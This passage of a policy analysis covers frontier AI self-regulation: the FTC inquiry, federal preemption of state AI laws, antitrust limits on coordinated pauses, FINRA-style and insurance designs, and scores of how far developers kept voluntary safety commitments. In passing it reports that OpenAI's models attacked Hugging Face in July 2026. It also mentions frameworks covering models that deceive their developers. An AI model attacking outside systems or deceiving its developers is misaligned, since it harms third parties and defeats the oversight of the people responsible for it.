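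In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which could include misleading people about what a product can do, and reportedly plans to question senior executives. The day before the subpoenas became public, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

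The inquiry gives developers a reason to be careful about what they claim. It gives them much less reason to adopt a common rule, because the FTC can pursue one company for its own conduct without requiring the others to do anything. A case about deception could even encourage vague promises, since it is harder to show that a company lied about how it tests its models if it never describes the tests. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, at the start of October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

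President Trump has presented existing law as an alternative to new rules. He wrote in September that he would "only encourage AI" and that the Justice Department and other agencies would "rein things in if we have to". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, but he also sits on the White House's AI task force. Developers may reasonably doubt that an administration this keen on AI would punish them severely.

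### The attempt to override state laws

The administration has put more effort into stopping state regulation than into writing federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some broadband funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

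The FTC joined the effort in July 2026, when it sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) emphasizes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the effort, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws without Congress.

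Federal pressure can deter state regulation even without a federal statute, though. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, before any court had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state Senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Neither case proves that federal pressure decided the outcome, since state legislators had other reasons to hesitate.

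These cases point to a gap in the theory. A company that fears a law can restrain itself, but it can also sue, lobby against the law, or ask the federal government to block it. If these options cost less than safety work, a stronger threat of regulation may only produce more lobbying. Lobbying can fail, however. In 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

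### What the new Congress might do

The bill with the best prospects in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original text would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that went further. Fiefia was among more than 200 state legislators who signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state laws, and he said at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

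Then Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan has since proposed to let stricter state laws stand. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

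The barriers to organising that Maxwell and colleagues describe are now much lower for campaigners for AI regulation. They no longer have to persuade voters that AI matters, and their allies control the committees. Some incoming committee chairs promise investigations, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group on AI safety that will also help to write bills.

But Trump can veto a bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. With their present numbers, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Senate's vote against the ten-year ban shows that Republicans will sometimes defend state laws, but voting to keep those laws is easier than defying a president of their own party to pass new federal rules.

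The threat of a strict federal law is moderate for 2027 and greater after that, especially if there is another serious incident. State regulation is the more immediate threat. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won five more attorney general offices, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill.

Some of the developers' behaviour fits this pattern. The Accord's signatories accepted deadlines only on 3 December, a month after the election. They may have done so to pre-empt regulation. But the Accord provided for further meetings, so the companies and the White House may always have meant to fill in the details later.

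### Why developers ask for regulation

The theory assumes that firms want to avoid regulation, yet some AI developers ask for it. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, before it became law. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses.

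Developers may want a law because they are worried about safety and cannot afford to act alone. In the example of the six firms, a law that made all of them follow the voluntary rules would cost each firm 20, and none could drop out. A firm that already follows the rules would pay nothing extra and would no longer compete with rivals that skip them. A sincere developer therefore has both a moral and a commercial reason to want a law.

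The other explanation is that regulation hurts smaller rivals more. If complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the same debate as Fiefia that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for small businesses. He was arguing for one national standard, which would also suit his larger members.

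The bills now under discussion would do little to help large developers in this way. The FRONTIER Act exempts anyone who trains below its computing threshold, and Fiefia's Utah bill put its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same $20 million would be 4% of revenue, a burden but hardly enough to keep it out of the market. There is more reason to suspect rules that would shut out open-weight models, such as a duty to withdraw a model after release.

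A company may also ask for a mild law to avoid a harsh one. A business group called Leadership Now Project wants the government to be able to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, and it also wants compulsory incident reporting and liability rules. A developer that fears these measures might prefer to help write a law on disclosure and audits now rather than face angry legislators after a disaster. It would then be trying to pre-empt stricter regulation with a weak law instead of voluntary rules.

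OpenAI's record fits more than one of these explanations. In 2024, a year after Altman's testimony, the company opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. It argued that the federal government should set such rules, a reasonable position but also a convenient one, because Congress was not close to passing a law.

These differences affect how well a threat can work. A developer that wants a law has less reason to restrain itself to prevent one, though it may still fear a badly written law. A developer that expects to defeat the law in court or in Congress also has little reason to restrain itself. xAI sued Colorado, while Anthropic endorsed California's law, so the same threat will not affect the two companies equally, even though both signed the Accord.

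Legislators could learn more about how committed the signatories are by proposing to turn the Accord's four layers of control into law. The signatories have already promised to adopt these measures whether or not the law requires them, so complying should add little expense beyond paperwork. A company that opposed the bill would have to explain which of the promised measures it did not want to be legally bound to keep.

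## Penalties for firms that break the rules

A legislature could attach official penalties to the Accord's promises, but an industry can also punish its own members. A firm is deterred from breaking a rule if the size of the penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, is greater than what the firm would gain.

In the earlier example, a developer gained $400 million by skipping a safety measure that would have delayed its model by four weeks. If that developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, only a penalty above $1.6 billion will deter it. California's maximum penalty is far smaller, at $1 million per violation. The European Union's maximum fine for a company with €40 billion in revenue is €1.2 billion, which would probably also be too small.

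### What an industry can do to a member

The easiest penalty to impose is exposure, which means telling the public or the firm's peers that the firm broke a rule. This hurts the firm only if the accuser has good evidence and the audience cares enough to act. METR could do this to Anthropic today if the company broke a rule, because METR has staff inside the company and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Nobody is in the same position at OpenAI, where none of the four outside assessments checks whether the company keeps its commitments.

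Expulsion works as a penalty when members need something that only the scheme provides. A brokerage firm expelled from FINRA can no longer trade securities for its customers. The Frontier Model Forum has no such power over its members, who joined voluntarily and could leave. It could presumably stop sending a member warnings about new attacks, but the other members would then lose that member's warnings. It has no power over companies that never joined, which according to Just Security include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and every start-up.

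Losing insurance would be a severe penalty for a nuclear utility that left the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It would hurt AI developers much less, because the policies on sale to them don't cover catastrophes. Customers and suppliers have more power over developers than insurers do. A large bank could cancel its contract, or a cloud company could refuse to rent out its chips, but neither has agreed to do so when a developer breaks a safety rule.

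A private body can also refer a member to a regulator, as INPO does when it finds serious problems at a plant. This is probably the strongest penalty now available against AI developers. A rival or an evaluator with evidence could go to the European Commission, to California's attorney general if the developer ignored its own safety framework, or to the FTC if the developer misled customers. But the threat works only when the developer was legally required to keep the promise or the promise was a misleading claim, and developers can often rewrite a promise before breaking it.

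### What antitrust law lets rivals do together

Rivals that agree to hold back, or to punish a company that doesn't, may break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", so the companies can't argue that the agreement was justified.

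*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger, find ways to reduce it, and resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

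The legal risk depends on what the developers promise each other. A developer that decides on its own to pause faces little risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se, because the companies would be promising to limit what they supply. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests would trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

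Sharing warnings carries much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack, not prices, output or business plans. The table applies both analyses to joint actions AI developers might take.

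| Joint act | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings and safety findings | Low | Developers can leave out commercial plans |
| Writing common safety standards | Low to moderate | Standards can improve products, but they can also shut out rivals |
| Letting one auditor trigger pauses | Moderate to high | One company's test result limits another's output |
| Agreeing to delay models | High | A court may treat the delay as a limit on output |
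| Punishing a company that breaks the delay | High | The penalty helps to prove that there was an agreement |

The last row is a serious problem for self-regulation. Felstead points out that verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

Expelling a member can also create antitrust risk. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, but it left room to do so where a cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed in order to compete. Expelling a firm from an AI standards body would therefore be fairly safe legally until customers insisted on the body's approval, which is also when expulsion would start to hurt the firm.

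Developers cannot count on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the developers. But a company making that argument in court would face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. If a joint delay cost customers $1 billion, the companies could owe them $3 billion.

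### The requests for an exemption

The Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidance on such collaborations, which dated from 2000, at the very end of its term, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). AI developers had not yet begun to ask for such guidance. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for views on what new guidance should cover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for work on AI safety and security, which are defined kinds of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge.

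Dario Amodei went further in September and called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies wondered whether this would strengthen the largest companies. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

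Officials responded coolly. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He offered to meet any developer with a concern but said on 17 September that none had asked. The administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI, according to an Argentine report, Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

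By early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Neither an exemption nor new guidance seems to have followed by early December.

Many antitrust specialists think developers don't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Almost none of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though most thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,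 call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

These critics are convincing about shared warnings and common tests, but less so about agreed delays. Kanter says that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, but a developer that delays alone may lose customers. A law requiring every developer to wait would solve this problem without an exemption, as Felstead notes, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

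Guidance from the agencies would also leave developers open to private lawsuits. Courts may find it persuasive, but it binds only the agencies. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

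A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. According to Just Security, the answer often takes months, so developers that wanted to pause together for six weeks after an accident might not get it in time.

### A self-regulatory body under federal supervision

FINRA can make rivals follow common rules without breaking antitrust law because Congress wrote the arrangement into statute. Thomas proposes the same for AI:

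1. Congress creates a supervising agency and requires every developer above a certain size to join a self-regulatory body.
2. The agency gives this role to the Frontier Model Forum. Each member has a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.
3. The Forum writes the rules, which might include a minimum testing period before release or a minimum share of revenue for safety. Major rules need public comment and the agency's approval. Smaller changes, such as an updated test, take effect immediately, but the agency can suspend them.
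4. The Forum enforces the rules, using fees from its members. It can fine a developer, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, end a company's ability to operate.
5. If the Forum fails to act, the agency can go to court itself.

If a model scores above the Forum's threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer must run further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer releases the model without doing so, the Forum can suspend the model and impose a fine that has the force of federal law.

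Developers would have to join, but careful ones would no longer lose business to rivals that skipped the tests, and they could discuss standards with competitors without fear of a lawsuit.

The main objection is that companies would control their own regulator. In finance, for example, researchers found in 1994 that Nasdaq stock dealers were avoiding quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers' self-regulatory body had not stopped them. Thomas replies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, responded by requiring more public representation on the board. He adds that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal process with public comment would at least make their influence easier to see.

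Government oversight of self-regulation depends on an agency with enough expertise to overrule the companies. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the SEC, which oversees it. A new AI agency would have to supervise some of the richest companies in the world from its first day.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would lack most of FINRA's powers. Without a law behind it, the body could not make anyone join, and it would face the ordinary antitrust risks if it punished a competitor. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among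 themselves before it got more involved.

Thomas's design stops being self-regulation when the agency gets the final say over rules and penalties. The companies would still write the first draft of the rules, but they would be using the government's power rather than their own.

### Insurance that sets safety terms

An insurer can punish a careless company by raising its premium, refusing to cover it or denying a claim. Trout proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance from a single insurer, preferably owned by the few leading developers it covers. The insurer would inspect each developer, set safety conditions and charge a premium based on that developer's risk. A developer could not meet the requirement by creating an insurer that covered only that developer.

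Companies cannot pay more in damages than they have, a weakness of ordinary lawsuits that insurance can correct. Suppose an accident would cause $500 billion of harm and the developer responsible is worth $50 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to the public but only $500 million to the developer. If the developer had to insure against the whole loss, the precaution could lower its premium by about $5 billion.

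This works only if the insurer notices the precaution. If it doesn't, the premium stays the same, and a fully insured developer has less financial reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Trout therefore expects insurance to reduce harm only where the insurer's checks and conditions outweigh this moral hazard.

Thomas doubts that insurers could handle such large and unfamiliar risks. Private insurers cover a nuclear plant for only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. At that level, the precaution in the example would lower the developer's premium by about $5 million, too little to change its behaviour. Thomas also notes that insurers have improved their customers' cybersecurity mainly by insisting on long-established measures, such as installing software updates promptly. Frontier AI has few such well-tested measures for insurers to demand.

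Trout's answer is a narrow requirement. It would leave out everyday product failures, which customers already punish, and cover the few catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single insurer would also have no competitors to undercut, so it would be less tempted to charge too little or ask too few questions. Developers would be more likely to face a proper inspection, but the design does not create hundreds of billions of dollars in cover. The insurer's power would come mostly from the legal requirement, since a developer it refused to insure could not legally carry on.

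If developers founded such an insurer voluntarily, the arrangement would be self-regulation, because they would own the body that set the terms. It would stop being self-regulation if an outside insurance company set the terms or the government made the insurance compulsory.

### Licensed private bodies that offer legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers lose protection from some lawsuits if they fall short of a high standard of care. The government would license several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods of inspection, and a developer could choose one or stay out altogether. If the body certified that the developer met a high standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, over harm that customers caused by misusing its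 models.

The size of this penalty depends on how much developers fear being sued. If a developer expected claims over misuse to cost it $300 million a year, and certification cost $100 million, joining would save it $200 million. If it expected courts to reject most of these claims, leaving it $50 million to pay, it would stay out. The design therefore works best where the law already holds developers responsible for what their users do. The private bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who Ball thinks risk antitrust trouble if they share it directly.

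Because the bodies would compete for members, each would be tempted to enforce its rules leniently. The proposed remedy is to punish the body as well as the developer. In the version Thomas describes, the government can withdraw a body's certification after one member's safety failure. Every other member then loses its legal protection too, so a careful developer would have good reason to avoid a lax body.

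Thomas thinks this remedy would fail for bodies with few members, because there would be little peer pressure. If perhaps a dozen frontier developers were spread across several bodies, all of those bodies could easily be too small. He suggests a minimum number of members, which would move the design closer to a single body like FINRA. He has a similar objection to California's Senate Bill 813. As it stood in April 2026, the bill would have had a state commission license "independent verification organizations", but participation was voluntary, so a developer that wanted to skip safety work could choose not to take part.

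In Ball's design, the licensed bodies rather than the developers decide what counts as enough care, so it is not strictly self-regulation even at the start. It would come closer if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic obtained a licence for their own standards body, because the three companies would then decide, under government supervision, how careful they had to be to avoid being sued.

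## How far developers have kept their commitments

Frontier AI developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, and for most of that time nobody could punish them for breaking one. Several groups have checked whether the companies kept their promises.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The most careful check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The eight commitments were worded too vaguely to score directly, so the team turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether outside experts had red-teamed the company's models. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team discussed the 24% of answers on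 which the two disagreed.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the scoring period ended. The companies did much better on some commitments than on others.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
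| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The top figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or images automatically got the points for the four questions on marking AI content. Without those questions, the overall average falls to 47%.

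Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. Wang and colleagues give two averages for the commitment to secure weights, which differ only because Palantir scores zero in their text but 100% in their table. Weight security is the weakest area by either average.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Signing early probably made little difference in itself. Six of the first seven were the companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices suited the commitments better.

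### Who met the Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories shortly after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

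The Midas Project found that all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague and incomplete risk thresholds, even if they had published on time. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with covering serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

xAI published only a draft in February. *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, a 2025 article, reports that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on any model xAI already had. The article also reports that the final version xAI had promised was missing. A later version is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline.

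By March 2025 there were twenty signatories, and METR counted published frameworks from twelve of them. The count was still twelve that December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

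### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices more generally. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, with a cutoff of 3 June. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

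| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Signed, no framework |
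| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Not signed |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Signed, framework published |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Not signed |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Signed, no framework |

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

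Such changes make compliance hard to measure, because a company that rewrites a promise before breaking it still appears to have kept it. The White House study avoided this problem by comparing every company with the same text, which none of them could change.

The panel also found weaknesses in how companies apply their frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers. xAI has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. No company had run controlled trials to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do harm.

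Comparisons between editions need some caution. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh partly because its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. But the institute had also just added an indicator for such incidents, and xAI did not answer the survey. The grades also rest on evidence from before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and before any company let in embedded evaluators.

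### Three disputed cases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Google DeepMind said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Fortune (2025) found that the company still hadn't published one. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release. That August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments", according to Fortune.

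Google's answer supports its claim that it did the testing, but Google had also promised to be open about safety. It called the first version a "preview", although the public could already use it. A three-week delay is long when a typical model keeps the lead for only about seven weeks. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after release.

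The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, is about what the company's safety framework requires. OpenAI classed the model as "High" for cyberattack skills. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI rejected the accusation, saying the framework requires those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

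Each side may sincerely believe its own reading, but OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. Under California's law, a court could in principle settle a dispute like this one.

Meta claimed that publishing material about its models' abilities and limits fulfilled its 2023 promise to share information. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only information shared beyond what a company makes public. Their reading seems closer to the promise's purpose, which was to inform other companies and governments. But the text did not define what would be enough, so Meta could judge for itself whether it had kept the promise.

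### What the scores cannot measure

Compliance scores depend mostly on what companies disclose. If two companies guard their model weights equally well but only one publishes its security policy, that company could earn full marks on weight security while the other gets zero. Companies also have good reason to withhold some details, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. The Future of Life Institute left security spending out of its index because companies rarely reveal it, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

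The chemical studies had much better data.

| | King and Lenox on Responsible Care | The AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Toxic releases | Mainly published evidence of safety practices |
| Where the data come from | Reports that the law required from every plant | Documents that companies chose to publish, and surveys |
| Firms outside the scheme | Over 1,300 | None in the White House study, two in the index |
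| Years before the promise | Three | None |

Careful reporting could make a chemical firm appear to pollute more, but an AI developer that publishes more usually looks safer than one that publishes less, even if their practices are the same.

Nobody knows what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. Some developers published safety frameworks as early as September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promise cannot have caused those. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to explain what they changed because of it. Companies would still be describing their own motives, but they would have to name a change that others could check.

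Z.ai and Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework, averaged 0.61 on the index, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not sign, averaged 0.67. Four companies are far too few to prove anything, but this rough comparison provides no evidence that signing alone made a company safer.

Graders also have their own views on AI risk and regulation. One member of the index's panel initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and another leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company can reasonably oppose such a ban and still keep all its commitments.

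These views probably affect the grades more than the ranking. Existential safety, the area covering plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, lowers every company's grade. Without it, Anthropic's C+ would rise to about a B-, but the top four companies would stay in the same order. The White House study used a different method and put the same three developers on top, although both sets of graders relied on many of the same public documents.

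### Whether the differences fit the conditions

The clearest pattern is that companies have mostly kept promises that cost them little, such as joining a forum or describing what a model can do. Four leading developers have weakened their promise to stop, which could cost them the most. This is what we would expect if self-regulation works only when safety measures are affordable. Companies also score low on securing model weights, which is expensive, but that may be partly because they keep their security measures secret.

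Reputation is less consistently linked to whether developers keep their commitments. The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum have well-known names to protect, and they scored best in the White House study. They earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but this explains only about three of the 34 percentage points between them and the other signatories. Apple and xAI are also famous, yet Apple came last in that study and xAI failed the index. Apple does not compete to build the most capable models, so it may have had less reason to treat the commitments as its own.

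Leaders' beliefs about risk match their companies' rankings at the top and bottom of the index. Anthropic, whose leaders warn most consistently about catastrophe, ranks first. The panel found that Mistral's leaders tend to play down such risks, and the company ranks last. But Elon Musk has also warned that AI could destroy humanity, and the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his AI company.

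The threat of regulation seems to have encouraged companies to publish fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers did so as American and European legal deadlines approached, though the documents still lacked firm thresholds and independent audits. Mistral does not fit this pattern even though it is based in the European Union, but the EU could not enforce its rules until two months after the institute's index stopped collecting evidence.

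The evidence is too limited to distinguish between these explanations. The developers with the best records are also large and well staffed, belong to the same trade body and attract the most attention from governments. Any of these factors could account for their scores, and there are too few companies to test each factor separately.

The lack of penalties is easier to see. Mistral was more than a year late with the framework it promised at Seoul, yet it joined the Paris pledge in November 2026 alongside companies that had published their frameworks.
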